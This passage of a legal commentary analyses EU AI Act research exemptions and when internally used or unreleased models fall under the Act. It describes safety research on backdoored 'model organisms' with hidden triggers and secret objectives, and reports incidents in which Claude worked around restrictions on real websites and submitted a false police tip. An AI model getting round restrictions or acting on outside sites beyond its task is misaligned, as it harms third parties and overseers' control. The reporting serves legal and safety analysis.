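A regulator would answer that the company has put the system into service, and that Article 2(6) uses the words "put into service" for the systems it excludes. The regulator has the better argument, because otherwise a developer could keep even its strongest general-purpose model outside the Act by building only research tools around it, even if it had not developed the model specifically for research.

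### Recital 109 and mere use

Recital 109 appears far more generous than Article 2(6). Under it, the duties for general-purpose models should be proportionate to the type of provider, and people who "develop or use models" for scientific research don't need to comply. It doesn't contain the words "specifically" or "sole", and "or" in the quoted phrase suggests that using a model for science is enough. On that reading, the Dublin company could train a model for every kind of office work, use it in its laboratory and claim the exemption.

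Pistillo points out that the recital can't have that effect under *Nilsson*, because Article 2(6) requires research to be the purpose of both development and use.

Another reading of the recital avoids the conflict. A scientist who uses another company's model is not its provider and has no duties for the model, so for users the recital only confirms what the articles already imply. For developers, a court can read the recital together with the stricter conditions in Article 2(6).

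The same sentence of recital 109 mentions non-professional users and encourages everyone it exempts to comply voluntarily. The legislators probably meant to exempt people for whom the duties would be disproportionate, not companies that spend tens of millions of euros on a training run. A literal reading would also contradict recital 97, under which the relevant duties "should always" apply to models with systemic risk.

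Recital 25 supports the same reading for AI systems. Systems that meet the conditions of Article 2(6) are exempt, but "any other AI system" used for research and development "should remain subject" to the Act. Wernick and Meding (2025), in *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices*, therefore warn AI researchers that the Act's duties could apply to them in many more cases than they expect.

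### Scientific or product-oriented research

If a company built a model only for research, whether Article 2(6) exempts it depends on whether that research is "scientific". Recital 25 mentions "product-oriented research" separately. Companies can do such research without complying with the Act until they put the resulting system or model into service or place it on the market. Pistillo concludes that product-oriented research is different from scientific research and that Article 2(6) covers only scientific research.

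The inference is not certain, because the recital mentions product-oriented research in connection with work *on* a model before release, while Article 2(6) concerns a finished model used *for* research. But if research aimed at a product also counted as scientific, a company could put a model into service to develop its products and never have any duties for it. The legislators can hardly have intended that, since they carefully limited the period in which product-oriented research is free of the Act.

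Pistillo also raises the possibility that "scientific research and development" refers to science in a more traditional sense and excludes AI research entirely. There is little to support this reading, since computer science is a science and recital 25 refers to scientific research on AI systems and models.

Other EU laws offer little help in defining scientific research. EU law has given it special treatment since a 1992 directive on rental and lending rights, but Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Mission without definition no more?* finds little formal definition. The EU's main law on chemicals does define research, so Wyber (2026) slightly overstates the gap in *What Counts as Scientific Research?* by writing that no EU instrument currently defines it in its operative provisions.

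### The definition in chemicals law

REACH, the 2006 regulation on chemicals, defines scientific research and development in Article 3(23). The definition covers experiments, analysis and research "under controlled conditions" that involve less than one tonne of a substance a year. Article 3(22) separately defines "product and process orientated" research as scientific development related to a product or to "the further development of a substance". REACH exempts scientific research from some of its duties and restrictions.

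Pistillo applies the distinction to the AI Act, using guidance from the European Chemicals Agency. Under that guidance, scientific research includes experiments and routine quality control at laboratory scale. Trials to scale up or improve a production process are product-oriented, whether they take place in a pilot plant or in full production. Conditions are controlled if the laboratory limits people's exposure to the substance, for instance by giving only qualified staff access to it and collecting the waste.

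From this, Pistillo derives two tests, one for the scale of the research and one for its purpose. Training a tiny network on an isolated computer to see how it stores facts would pass both. A project to make the company's chips run training more efficiently would fail the purpose test, because Pistillo treats research as product-oriented if it aims to enhance or scale AI capabilities, AI products or the training process.

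This reading is wider than the word "product" suggests, but REACH, the chemicals law, supports it. Under REACH, a company that develops a substance further is doing product-oriented research whether or not it has a product to sell. By analogy, the Dublin company would be doing product-oriented research when it uses its model to build a stronger one, even though it sells nothing. It therefore couldn't rely on Article 2(6), though that wouldn't bring the model within the Act.

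The definition also shows that using scientific methods isn't enough to qualify, because REACH calls product-oriented research "scientific development" too. A company can run careful, well-documented experiments and still be working on a product.

### The broader view in data protection law

Recital 159 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, calls for a much broader interpretation of scientific research, one that includes applied research, privately funded research and technological development. According to Pistillo, Finck and others have compared the AI Act with the GDPR, while another chapter of the commentary is more critical of the comparison.

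The two laws would classify some kinds of automated AI research very differently:

| Research task | Chemicals law | Data protection law |
|---|---|---|
| Studying how small networks compute | Scientific | Scientific |
| Testing new training ideas in small experiments | Scientific unless the aim is a stronger model | Scientific |
| Making training run faster on the company's chips | Product-oriented | Probably scientific, as technological development |
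| Running the main training of the next commercial model | Product-oriented | Arguable |

On the broad view, an AI company could describe almost its entire research department as scientific. It would still have to show that it developed the model specifically and solely for research, but it could do so if it trained a dedicated "AI researcher" and used it for nothing else.

The broad view fits the GDPR better than the AI Act because research status has more limited effects under the GDPR. As *The future regulation of artificial intelligence systems in healthcare services* explains, researchers can reuse personal data without fresh consent and can refuse some requests to erase it. They must still comply with the rest of the GDPR. Under Article 2(6), by contrast, a model that qualifies falls outside the whole AI Act, so a broad definition would remove far more protection. It would also largely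 erase the distinction in recital 25, since technological development and applied research are often product-oriented.

The GDPR is right, however, to include privately funded research. Article 2(6) does not limit the exclusion to universities, and a company can do basic research. Meszaros and colleagues take into account whether an organisation is public or private, but for them the decisive question is whether the work is exclusively scientific.

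### The objection from large-scale science

One objection to the chemicals law's scale test is that some basic science is done on a very large scale. Pistillo mentions the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, where one collaboration's paper announcing the Higgs boson had around 3,000 authors. That work was clearly not product-oriented. Advanced AI may make other large scientific projects possible, and the EU's treaties commit the Union to strengthening its scientific and technological bases. A model for particle physics should not lose the exclusion just because it is large.

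The limit of one tonne makes sense for chemicals, because a small quantity can usually do only limited damage if it escapes. A regulator can judge much less about the potential damage from AI by looking at the number of researchers or the size of the computer. The other part of the test, "controlled conditions", is more useful. The collider is vast but tightly controlled, whereas even a small project is not tightly controlled if it runs a single AI agent with internet access and the right to change its company's code.

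But Article 2(6) doesn't mention controlled conditions, and a court can't simply add a safety requirement from a chemicals law. The court could treat poor controls as evidence that a company is using a model for everyday work rather than an experiment, but the main question would still be the purpose of the research.

Purpose is harder to judge than scale. Pistillo gives the example of an AI model that might invent a new way for networks to learn, which its developer might then use in its next generation of products. The example shows how unclear the exemption's boundary becomes if purpose alone decides. The fairest approach is to look at what the developer wanted when it put the model to work, rather than at how the results were later used. A university could honestly say that it only wanted to understand learning, but a company whose business is selling models would find that harder to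 argue, especially if the project was part of its product plans.

### The guidance that the Commission promised

The Commission has recognised that companies and researchers need more help with these questions. Its guidelines on prohibited practices are of limited use to a developer deciding whether automated AI research is scientific, because they concern the Act's bans. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists those bans, which include harmful manipulation and social scoring, and presents the guidelines as support for applying them.

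In its FAQ, the European Commission restates Article 2(6) for models almost word for word, directly after explaining when internal use counts as placing on the market. It doesn't explain what "scientific" means.

In January 2026, Interoperable Europe's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act through clear guidance* reported that stakeholders wanted more detail on the research exemptions. The European Commission responds in *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* that it "will make this a priority". The same statement lists eleven sets of guidelines for 2026, on subjects from high-risk classification to quality management, but none is specifically about research.

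The Commission does not appear to have published the promised guidance on Article 2(6). It started publishing draft guidance on other parts of the Act in May 2026, beginning with transparency, according to NSF's *Draft guidance on the implementation of the EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689)* (2026). The Article 2(6) guidance may contain little about frontier AI, because the requests the Commission mentions mainly concern pre-clinical research and the development of medicines and medical devices. Mondaq's *EU guidance details how technical and clinical standards converge* notes that joint guidance for medical devices already discusses the research exemption in clinical studies.

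A definition of scientific research may come first from data protection law. In November 2025, the Commission proposed adding one to the GDPR. Wyber reports that it would include technological development and demonstration, and that research could pursue a commercial interest. The research would also have to aim to contribute to society's general knowledge and wellbeing and meet the ethical standards of its field.

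The two members of the European Parliament in charge of the proposal have since put forward opposing versions. Aura Salla's version follows the OECD's general template for research and development. Marina Kaljurand's drops the sentence on commercial interests and counts only autonomous work in the public interest as research. Some other members want to state expressly that developing, training and testing AI can be scientific research, while others want to state that it can't.

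Whichever version is adopted, it would not automatically apply to the AI Act. But a court with no other definition to apply would probably look at it, and Wyber expects it to become a reference point for other EU laws. If Parliament and Council declared AI training to be scientific research under the GDPR, developers would quote that in a dispute over Article 2(6). They would still face the distinction in recital 25, which the GDPR doesn't contain.

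### A small model for interpretability research

Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out what a neural network computes internally. OpenAI trained models similar in design to GPT-2, its language model from 2019, and forced most of the connections to zero to make the remaining ones easier to understand. Pistillo uses this work as an example of scientific research because it is small and controlled and often has no immediate use in products.

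If OpenAI built such a model only for this research and used it for nothing else, Article 2(6) applies under any of the definitions. But training a network of that size probably took far less than 10^23 FLOP, so it would not normally count as a general-purpose model, and OpenAI would have no model duties even without the exclusion.

The exclusion would matter more if the same researchers studied the company's most capable model. Their work would be just as scientific, but the company did not develop that model for their research. Examining it would create no new duties, and any duties that already applied to the model would remain.

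### A model trained to misbehave

Safety researchers sometimes train models to have a dangerous flaw in order to study it. They call these models "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists use. In one experiment, researchers gave models a hidden trigger for bad behaviour and then tested whether safety training removed it. Others trained models on a narrow set of harmful examples to see whether the models became misaligned more generally, or gave a model a secret objective to see whether auditors could detect it. Pistillo considers these further examples of scientific research because they demonstrate possible failures under controlled conditions and don't aim to improve a product.

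It is harder to say whether researchers have "specifically developed" such a model, because they usually take an existing model and train it a little further. If a developer does this to its own commercial model, the Commission regards the further-trained version as the same model. Oddly, the altered copy would then legally be the commercial model, which nobody developed only for research.

Article 2(6) can't require that. The Commission adopted its approach so that developers wouldn't have to treat each product update as a new model, and a copy deliberately damaged in a laboratory is not a product update. A court should ask why the researchers made the altered copy. If they made it only for the experiment and never use it for anything else, the exclusion should cover the copy, while the developer keeps its duties for the commercial model.

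The Commission considers that university researchers who alter somebody else's model normally become the provider of the altered version only if they use more than a third of the original training compute. Few experiments come close to that, so most of these researchers would have no duties as model providers even if Article 2(6) didn't apply.

### A model that helps to build its successor

Developers are more likely to call automated AI research scientific than any other use of a model, and applying the exclusion there would also do the most damage. The Dublin company's model also does ordinary programming work, so it fails the "sole purpose" condition whether or not its research is scientific.

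The company could respond by training a separate model specifically to do AI research, giving only its researchers access and banning every other use. It would then have a serious argument that it developed and uses the model solely for that purpose.

Whether the exclusion applies depends on what the model is used to research. If the company plans to sell the model's successor, the research is product-oriented and the exclusion doesn't apply. If it plans to keep the successor in-house, it could argue that there is no product. The exclusion still doesn't apply under the approach borrowed from chemicals law, because the company is trying to increase its models' capabilities. The company would have a good chance of qualifying under the broad approach of data protection law.

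The chemicals-law approach is the better one here. Otherwise, a developer could use a rule meant to protect the freedom of science to keep the whole feedback loop, in which each model designs a stronger one, outside the Act. If a company has a model improve the company's training code, science is no longer the model's only purpose, even if the company also uses it for scientific projects, such as a study of why large networks learn faster than small ones.

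### The model behind 722 mathematics manuscripts

*OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, October 2026) reports that on 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. The public could read the manuscripts but could not use the model. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi Mowshowitz, October 2026) says that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt.

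Suppose OpenAI had its model do this work in the Union. Proving theorems is scientific research under either borrowed definition, unless a court took the scale test literally and objected to the number of problems. The results add to general knowledge, and mathematicians can use them without paying OpenAI. The manuscripts also advertise what the company's models can do, but university research doesn't become commercial just because universities gain prestige from their discoveries.

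The publication doesn't rule out the exclusion either, because Article 2(6) covers a research model's output as well as the model. But OpenAI would have to show that it developed the model specifically and solely for scientific research. If it trained a general-purpose model for future products and tried it on mathematics first, the exclusion doesn't apply, however valuable the proofs are. It also doesn't apply if OpenAI's employees use the model to write code as well.

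If OpenAI had instead trained the model only to do mathematics, it would have a strong case for the exemption under Article 2(6) but might not need it. A model that can do little except prove theorems may not be general enough to count as a general-purpose model, in which case the duties for those models would not apply. The exemption would matter most for a broadly capable model that OpenAI trained and used only for science. Few companies are likely to pay for a frontier training run and then limit the model to that use.

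Without the exclusion, OpenAI could still argue that it hasn't placed the model on the market, since readers received manuscripts and not access to the model. A regulator might cite the Commission's example of internal processes and argue that the manuscripts are a product OpenAI couldn't have provided without the model. But it is doubtful that posting free mathematics papers amounts to providing a product or service to third parties. The regulator's case would be much stronger if OpenAI used the same model to write proofs for paying customers.

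## Research and testing before release: Articles 2(8) and 3(63)

A company that uses its model for too much ordinary work to call it a research tool can still argue that the model is unfinished. Article 2(8) excludes from the Act "any research, testing or development activity" on systems or models before their developer places them on the market or puts them into service. Other EU law still applies to that work, and the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) contains a similar exception. Both provisions appear in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, a copy of the Act's text as of 27 July 2026.

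Neither provision helps a company much once its employees rely on the model for daily work. That point is hard to identify because leading developers give models to their staff while still training them.

### Work on a model and work done with it

Article 2(8) excludes certain activities, unlike Article 2(6), which excludes certain models. Pistillo explains that Article 2(6) is about using a model to produce research, while Article 2(8) is about the research done before a model enters use. A model that predicts protein structures may fall under Article 2(6) for its whole life. A chatbot in training falls under Article 2(8) until its developer deploys it, even though it isn't a scientific tool. Recital 25 confirms that Article 2(8) also covers research aimed at a product.

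Automated AI research involves both a working model and an unfinished one. When the Dublin company's model tests designs for its successor, the exclusion in Article 2(8) covers only the successor, which is the model under development. The company might argue that "any" activity regarding the successor includes using the older model as a tool. But then a company could sell a model to thousands of customers and suspend its duties whenever its own researchers used that model for development.

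It is less clear which stages of development Article 2(8) covers. Pistillo lists the usual stages as planning and experiments with designs and data, pre-training (which produces a base model), and post-training (which improves it). He leaves open whether the article covers all of these or only some. The word "any" suggests that it covers them all, as long as the model is not yet in use.

### An exception inside the definition

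Article 3(63) excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before they are placed on the market from the definition of a general-purpose AI model. An excluded model therefore can't be a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, however much compute went into it. Recital 97 repeats the exception but adds that these activities must be the model's "sole purpose".

| | Article 2(8) | Article 3(63) | Recital 97 |
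|---|---|---|---|
| What falls outside | Activities, from the whole Act | Models, from the definition | Models, from the definition |
| Kinds of work | Research, testing, development | Research, development, prototyping | Research, development, prototyping |
| Must be the only purpose | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Ends with | Placing on the market or putting into service | Placing on the market | Placing on the market |
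| Real-world testing | Not excluded | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Suppose the Dublin staff run experiments on their unreleased model and also use it to write ordinary software. Under the article alone, the company can point out that it uses the model for research, but the exception does not apply under the recital because research is not the only purpose.

The better view is that Article 3(63) leaves mixed use open and that the recital may help to settle the question. The company would object that a recital cannot add a condition to a definition, and that the legislators would have written "sole" into Article 3(63), as they did in Article 2(6), if they had wanted it there. But if some research were enough, a single experiment would take a model out of the definition, and every developer experiments on its models. The recital's reading also fits ordinary speech. We would not say that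 a flat is "used for storage" because the family living there keeps a few boxes in it.

The extra words have limited effect, however. If the exception does not apply, the Dublin model is a general-purpose model, but being one does not place it on the market. If ordinary use by staff does place it on the market, the exception ends with or without the word "sole".

The words matter mainly because they block a circular argument. Article 3(9) defines placing on the market as making a *general-purpose* model available, so a developer could argue that a model within the exception is not a general-purpose model and that nothing the company does with it internally can place it on the market. If research has to be the sole purpose, a company whose staff also use the model for ordinary work can't argue this. For a model used purely for research, a court would have to reject the argument on other grounds.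 It could easily do so, because the same argument would let a developer sell a former research model without ever placing it on the market. The exception must therefore end with the act of placing the model on the market.

"Used for research" could also describe a model that researchers work *with*, not just one that they work *on*. An unreleased model that did nothing but AI research would then fall outside the definition, and its developer wouldn't have to show that the research was scientific. But this would make the exception much wider than Article 2(6), whose strict conditions would have little point for general-purpose models. The word "prototyping" also counts against this reading, because it suggests work towards the model's own release.

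In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission quotes the definition without explaining the exception. The closest it comes to an explanation is a footnote on the threshold of 10^23 FLOP. The Commission had proposed a different value, based partly on smaller models that academic groups and research non-profits had trained only for research, but then decided that these were "unrepresentative" of the models the Act should cover. This does little to help a commercial developer, since the Commission was talking about non-commercial organisations.

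### "Before" a release that never happens

A developer may intend never to release its model. Whether that model can be "before" its placing on the market depends on whether "before" implies that the model will eventually be placed on the market.

If "before" presupposes a later release, neither provision covers a model that stays in-house permanently, and the Dublin company couldn't describe a permanent internal tool as an unfinished product. But many prototypes never become products, and a developer may delete one after a week. On this reading, the exclusions would protect prototypes that succeed but not those that fail, which can't be what the legislators wanted. A court could look at the company's plans instead of the outcome, but plans change, and a company that wanted the exclusion would say that it might release the model one day.

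If "before" only means "not yet", the exclusions cover failed prototypes. The recitals fit this reading better because they don't imply that every project leads to a release. In recital 25, the duty to comply arises "where" a system is placed on the market or put into service as a result of the research, and recital 97 similarly uses "when".

On this second reading, a model that its developer never releases could stay in the excluded period forever. But the activity also has to be research, testing or development. A programmer in Dublin who uses the model to write a tool for booking meeting rooms is not developing the model. The exclusion therefore lasts indefinitely only if the company does nothing with the model except research, test or develop it.

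A company could still try to stretch the period by never declaring its model finished, training it a little more, giving each new version to its staff and calling all of it development. Pistillo answers that "prior to" in Article 2(8) means before any deployment, inside or outside the company. Apollo Research, summarizing the earlier version of his analysis, wrote that Article 2(8) "seems to confirm" that the Act begins to apply at that point.

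For systems, this follows from the text, because the exclusion ends when the company puts the system into service, including for its own use. For models, the conclusion is weaker. The exception in Article 3(63) ends only when the model is placed on the market, and the end of an exclusion does not create a duty. If a company can't supply a model to itself and the integration rule does not cover own use, the Dublin model loses the protection of Article 2(8) on its first day of ordinary use, but the company still has no duties for it.

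"Before" is better read as "not yet", provided that courts enforce the limit to research, testing and development. The exclusion then covers abandoned prototypes but not the tools a company uses every day.

### Whether Article 2(8) adds anything

Michèle Finck has raised the more basic objection that if duties start only at release, the Act already does not apply to earlier work, and Article 2(8) adds little. Pistillo comes close to agreeing when he writes that the provision is fully consistent with the scope clause rather than an exception to it.

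One reply is that the legislators wanted to reassure researchers, which a rule can do even if it only confirms what a careful lawyer would have concluded. Parliament and Council gave a similar reassurance in the EU's 2026 amending law, which bans certain AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. One of its recitals treats adversarial testing for compliance with the ban as legitimate where national law provides a defence. Article 2(8) already excludes much of that testing when it takes place before release, though the recital also helps people who test systems after release.

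A second reply is that Article 2(8) has a real effect on systems. Under Article 2(1)(b), the Act also applies to deployers in the Union, so a laboratory in Berlin that tries out another team's unfinished prototype could be a deployer even though nobody has placed the prototype on the market. Article 2(8) makes clear that the Act does not cover the laboratory's tests. This reply does not apply to models, because the Act has no category of deployers for them.

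Article 2(8) also matters more if some duties for models with systemic risk apply during development, before release, because it would then either exclude those duties or conflict with them.

Article 2(8)'s effect on systems is enough to give it a purpose. This would answer a regulator who reversed Finck's objection and argued that the provision would be pointless unless the Act otherwise covered some work on unreleased models.

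In a dispute over an unreleased model, Finck's point mostly works against the developer. A company that has not placed its model on the market has no duties and hardly needs Article 2(8), and once it has placed the model on the market, the exclusion no longer applies. The company benefits from the provision only if it can persuade a court that what looks like internal use is still testing.

### Where testing ends and use begins

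Developers release a new model with a system card, which reports how they tested the model and what risks they found. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Pistillo quotes, Anthropic writes that the snapshots it gave its staff were "for provisional internal use and evaluation". In the card for Opus 4.7, Anthropic writes that it had used the model "substantially" before release.

A developer can argue that all of this is testing. Employees who try a model on real problems find faults that prepared tests miss, and the company can fix those faults in the next snapshot. Provisional snapshots also resemble the Blue Guide's pre-production units.

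The regulator answers that a programmer who gives a snapshot a real task and keeps the code has used it for its intended purpose. If the snapshot runs inside a coding tool, this use fits the Blue Guide's description of putting a product into service. It doesn't matter that a colleague also records how often the tool fails.

Both descriptions can be true of the same afternoon's work. One way to separate them is to ask what the company would do if the trial had nothing more to teach it. If it would take the model away from its staff, it was testing. If it would leave the model in place because the work now depends on it, the trial has become use. Several facts would help a court to answer this:

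- whether the company or the employees choose the tasks;
- whether employees may rely on the output in finished work;
- whether anyone collects the results and changes the model because of them;
- whether the trial has an end date.

None of this is in an official text, but it settles the easy cases. Three engineers who run prepared tasks on a snapshot are testing it, while staff at a company that has made the model its default assistant are using it. A case in between would be fifty volunteers who do real work with a snapshot for two weeks and fill in a feedback form each evening. Article 2(8) probably still covers this, because it does not require testing to be the only purpose. The exception in the Article 3(63) definition would be harder to claim, because recital 97 requires research, development and prototyping to be the only purpose.

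By this standard, Anthropic's use of Opus 4.6 may have started as testing and become ordinary use as more employees adopted it. The word "substantially" suggests that Opus 4.7 was further along in that shift. These short descriptions don't settle whether either model was still being tested, because a company can use a model substantially while testing it. A regulator would want to see the instructions that employees received.

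When uptake is gradual, it is also hard to fix the date from which any duties would run, because nobody can identify the day on which use became broad. A better date is the day the company first allowed employees to use the model for ordinary work, since the company makes that decision and can document it. For the coding agent in Paris, the short trial before 1 February 2027 would fall under Article 2(8), but the general launch on that day would not.

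This date matters more because the Commission considers all versions from one large training run to be the same model. If staff start ordinary work with an early snapshot in March, and that counts as placing the model on the market, Article 2(8) no longer covers the training that continues until June. This is strict, but otherwise a company could restart the excluded period with every new snapshot. The dispute affects whether the duties ever begin for a model that stays in-house, but it concerns only a few months for a model that is later released, such as the six that GPT-4 spent in internal use.

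The European Commission has promised to prioritise guidance on the research exemptions. This guidance may help, because the requests for it also concern Article 2(8).

### Tests that reach the outside world

Article 3(57) defines testing in real-world conditions as temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather reliable data and check that the system complies with the Act. Such a test does not count as placing the system on the market or putting it into service if it meets the conditions in Article 57 or Article 60. Article 57 covers regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test systems under an authority's supervision, and Article 60 covers tests outside them. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* says these tests involve human participants and prior approval by the authorities, and warns that the boundary between them and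 laboratory work is often blurred.

AI agents blur the distinction further, because a developer can connect an agent to the live internet while testing it in-house. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

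In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, Fortune reported in October in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*. The site marked the tip as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Article 2(8) could not have excluded this, because Anthropic had released Haiku 4.5 long before. The website was also American. But the same thing could happen with an unreleased model and a European website.

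Suppose the French developer evaluates its coding agent with live internet access before any employee uses it for work, and the agent sends a false tip to the police in Lyon. These are real-world conditions in the ordinary sense of the words, because the test isn't run in a simulation and a real officer reads the tip, even though the developer would call it a laboratory test that went wrong.

The accident fits the legal definition of "testing in real-world conditions" in Article 3(57) less well. The developer was probably measuring what the agent could do rather than checking whether it complied with the Act, and reporting murders is not a coding agent's intended purpose. If a court applied the definition literally, the accident would not count as such testing, and Article 2(8) would still exclude it. A careless evaluation would then keep an exclusion that a careful trial with a written plan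 and consenting participants would lose. A court could avoid this result by giving the phrase its ordinary meaning in Article 2(8), though courts normally follow a law's own definitions.

Even a regulator who won this point would gain little. The developer would lose the exclusion for the test, but the Act imposes almost no duties for a coding agent as a system. Article 3(57) concerns only systems and does not place the model inside the agent on the market. The exception in Article 3(63) does not mention real-world testing, so a model under development can stay outside the definition even while its developer tests it on the open internet. The developer would still have to answer for the false tip under other laws.

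The result could be different if the agent sent the tip while an employee was using it for ordinary work. Article 2(8) would not apply then, and under the integration rule the developer would have the model duties, including the duty to report serious incidents. A tip that the police discard as spam would hardly count as a serious incident, but an attack on a hospital's computers could. A developer would therefore have a strong reason to classify such an attack as part of an evaluation.

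Five days after Anthropic's report, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented incidents at AI labs as the first test of EU enforcement. The Commission can at least start from the fact that a released model such as Haiku 4.5 has a provider. If a model were unreleased, the Commission would first have to show that the company had stopped testing it and started using it, and most of the evidence would be in the company's own records.

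## Duties that begin before release

A developer may have duties under the Act long before anyone uses its model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies throughout a model's lifecycle, which starts with training. The Commission may also expect a developer to report a model before training begins. Pistillo warns against confusing these early duties with the question of whether the Act covers models used only internally. A company that plans to release a model in September may have to assess its risks in June, but it doesn't follow that a company that never releases its model must do the same. The Act can still cover an unreleased version of a released model if that version counts as part of the released model's lifecycle.

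### One model from pre-training onwards

After pre-training gives a language model its general abilities, developers improve it by fine-tuning it on selected examples and by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and act as a helpful assistant. Two versions that share their pre-training can therefore have very different abilities.

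The European Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the "large pre-training run", which may follow smaller experimental runs. It treats everything the provider later develops from that run as part of the same model, whether before or after release. The Commission chose this broad approach because developers constantly compress, merge and retrain their networks, which makes it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins.

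The term "lifecycle" comes from recitals 114 and 115, not Article 55, although Article 55(1)(b) does cover risks from a model's development. The Commission expects providers to assess risks continuously, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions. Giving thousands of employees a much more capable version of a model would probably be a key decision, although the Commission doesn't list which decisions count.

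The AI Office's April 2025 consultation draft would have treated a developer's own further training as creating a distinct model if it significantly changed the systemic risk, and would have presumed such a change above roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission dropped this rule in July. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, points out that the original provider's later work now never creates a new model, and that a compute threshold applies only to other companies.

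If a developer pre-trains a network with 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP and then uses another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the Commission still counts the result as one model, even though more than half of the compute came after pre-training. If another company modified the pre-trained network, it would become the provider of a new model after using a third of the original compute, or 8 × 10^24 FLOP.

### An unreleased version of a released model

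A developer might sell a cautious version of its model and keep a stronger one, built from the same pre-training run, for its own researchers. Under the Commission's approach, the developer places the model on the market when it first sells the cautious version. The stronger version counts as the same model, so the duties in Article 55 already apply to it. The developer has to assess the risks of both versions, protect both from theft and report serious incidents involving either.

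This is a firmer basis for covering an internal version than the arguments about internal use, because a regulator doesn't have to show that employees are part of a market or that a recital can make in-house use count as a release. The developer also can't rely on the exclusion for research before release, because it has already placed the model on the market.

The argument is weakest in its claim that the two versions are one model, which rests on non-binding guidelines. Recital 97 states that developers may modify or fine-tune models "into new models", and it doesn't limit this to other companies' modifications. The Blue Guide also treats a product as potentially new after important changes to its performance, purpose or type. The European Commission cites both passages in discussing modifications by other companies, but a developer could cite them for its own work. If the developer had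 spent more compute on the internal version's later training than on the original pre-training, a court might well agree that the internal version is a new model.

A developer that argues that heavily retrained versions are new models would also have to treat them as new models when it sells them, and prepare separate documentation and a separate training summary for each. For an internal version that differs only by some fine-tuning, the Commission's approach is much more convincing than the alternative, under which every small update could count as a new model.

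The approach can also delay the duties, because the Commission applies the August 2027 deadline for older models to their whole lifecycle. If a developer released a model in early 2025 and built a far stronger internal version from the same pre-training run in 2026, the August 2027 deadline would apply to the internal version too.

Whether the Act already covers Anthropic's unreleased "Model 2" could depend on which pre-training run produced it. If Anthropic built Model 2 from the same run as a model that it had placed on the Union market, the Commission would regard Model 2 as already covered. If Model 2 had its own run, the Commission would need another argument. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos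 Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. These scores don't show whether Model 2 had its own pre-training run, since further training can also improve a model. The commentary suggests that Model 2 may be highly specialised for internal tasks, or too capable or dangerous to release, but neither explanation would show which run it came from.

### A new pre-training run

If a developer starts a new large pre-training run, the result is a different model, even if the design and most of the data are the same. The AI Office stated this in its draft, and it follows from the final guidelines because each lifecycle begins with such a run. Releasing the old model therefore does not change the new one's legal status. If the developer never releases the new model, the Act covers it only if internal use can count as placing it on the market.

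Coverage can therefore depend on an engineering choice that has little to do with risk. The Act might cover only one of two equally dangerous internal models that do the same work, because only that one shares its pre-training with a product. A developer could keep its best model outside the Act by pre-training it separately, but a new run is expensive if the only aim is to avoid compliance work. More likely, a developer would need a new run anyway to improve its models and then decide not to release the result.

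The guidelines don't make clear what counts as a new run. A developer can start a large run from the trained network of a released model instead of from random numbers. This further develops the old model, but it may also fit the European Commission's description of pre-training as a "foundational" run on a large amount of data. The Commission's instructions for calculating compute include the compute used for the earlier network in the total, but they don't establish whether the result is one model or two.

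Merging raises a similar problem. If a developer averages the weights of two networks and has released only one of them, the merged network comes from both pre-training runs. The Commission again counts the compute of both without explaining which lifecycle the merged network belongs to. The safest assumption for the developer is that it belongs to the released model's lifecycle, since part of it comes from that model's pre-training.

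### A large model that teaches a smaller one

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" network to imitate a larger "teacher". The student is cheaper to run, so the developer may sell it without releasing the teacher. If the two count as one model, selling the student also places the teacher on the market; otherwise, the developer has released only the student.

The European Commission's guidelines support both answers to whether a teacher and its student are the same model. The Commission names distillation among the techniques that led it to define a model broadly, and a student does in a sense develop from the teacher's pre-training. But the Commission's method for calculating a model's compute leaves out the compute used to train "parent" models in distillation, "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model". A teacher can therefore be the same model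 as its student or a different one, and the Commission doesn't explain how to tell.

Whether an unreleased teacher model and its released student are separate models can decide whether Article 55 applies. Suppose a developer trains a teacher with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and never releases it. The developer then uses 2 × 10^24 FLOP to generate answers from the teacher, keeps those answers private, and uses 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train the student on them. The Commission counts the compute used to generate private training data, including discarded answers, but not the compute used to train the teacher. The student's total is 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold of 10^25. If the two are separate models, the Act doesn't presume that the student has systemic risk, and releasing the student doesn't place the teacher on the market.

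Whether a student and its teacher count as one model should depend on how the developer made the student. If the developer removed parts of the teacher's network and retrained the rest, the student contains part of the teacher, and it makes sense to treat them as one model. A student with its own large pre-training run has its own lifecycle, even if it later learns from the teacher's answers. The hardest case is a student that starts from random weights and learns everything from the teacher. This training builds the student's general abilities, so it could itself be the large pre-training run. Since the student contains none of the teacher's network, treating them as two models seems more natural.

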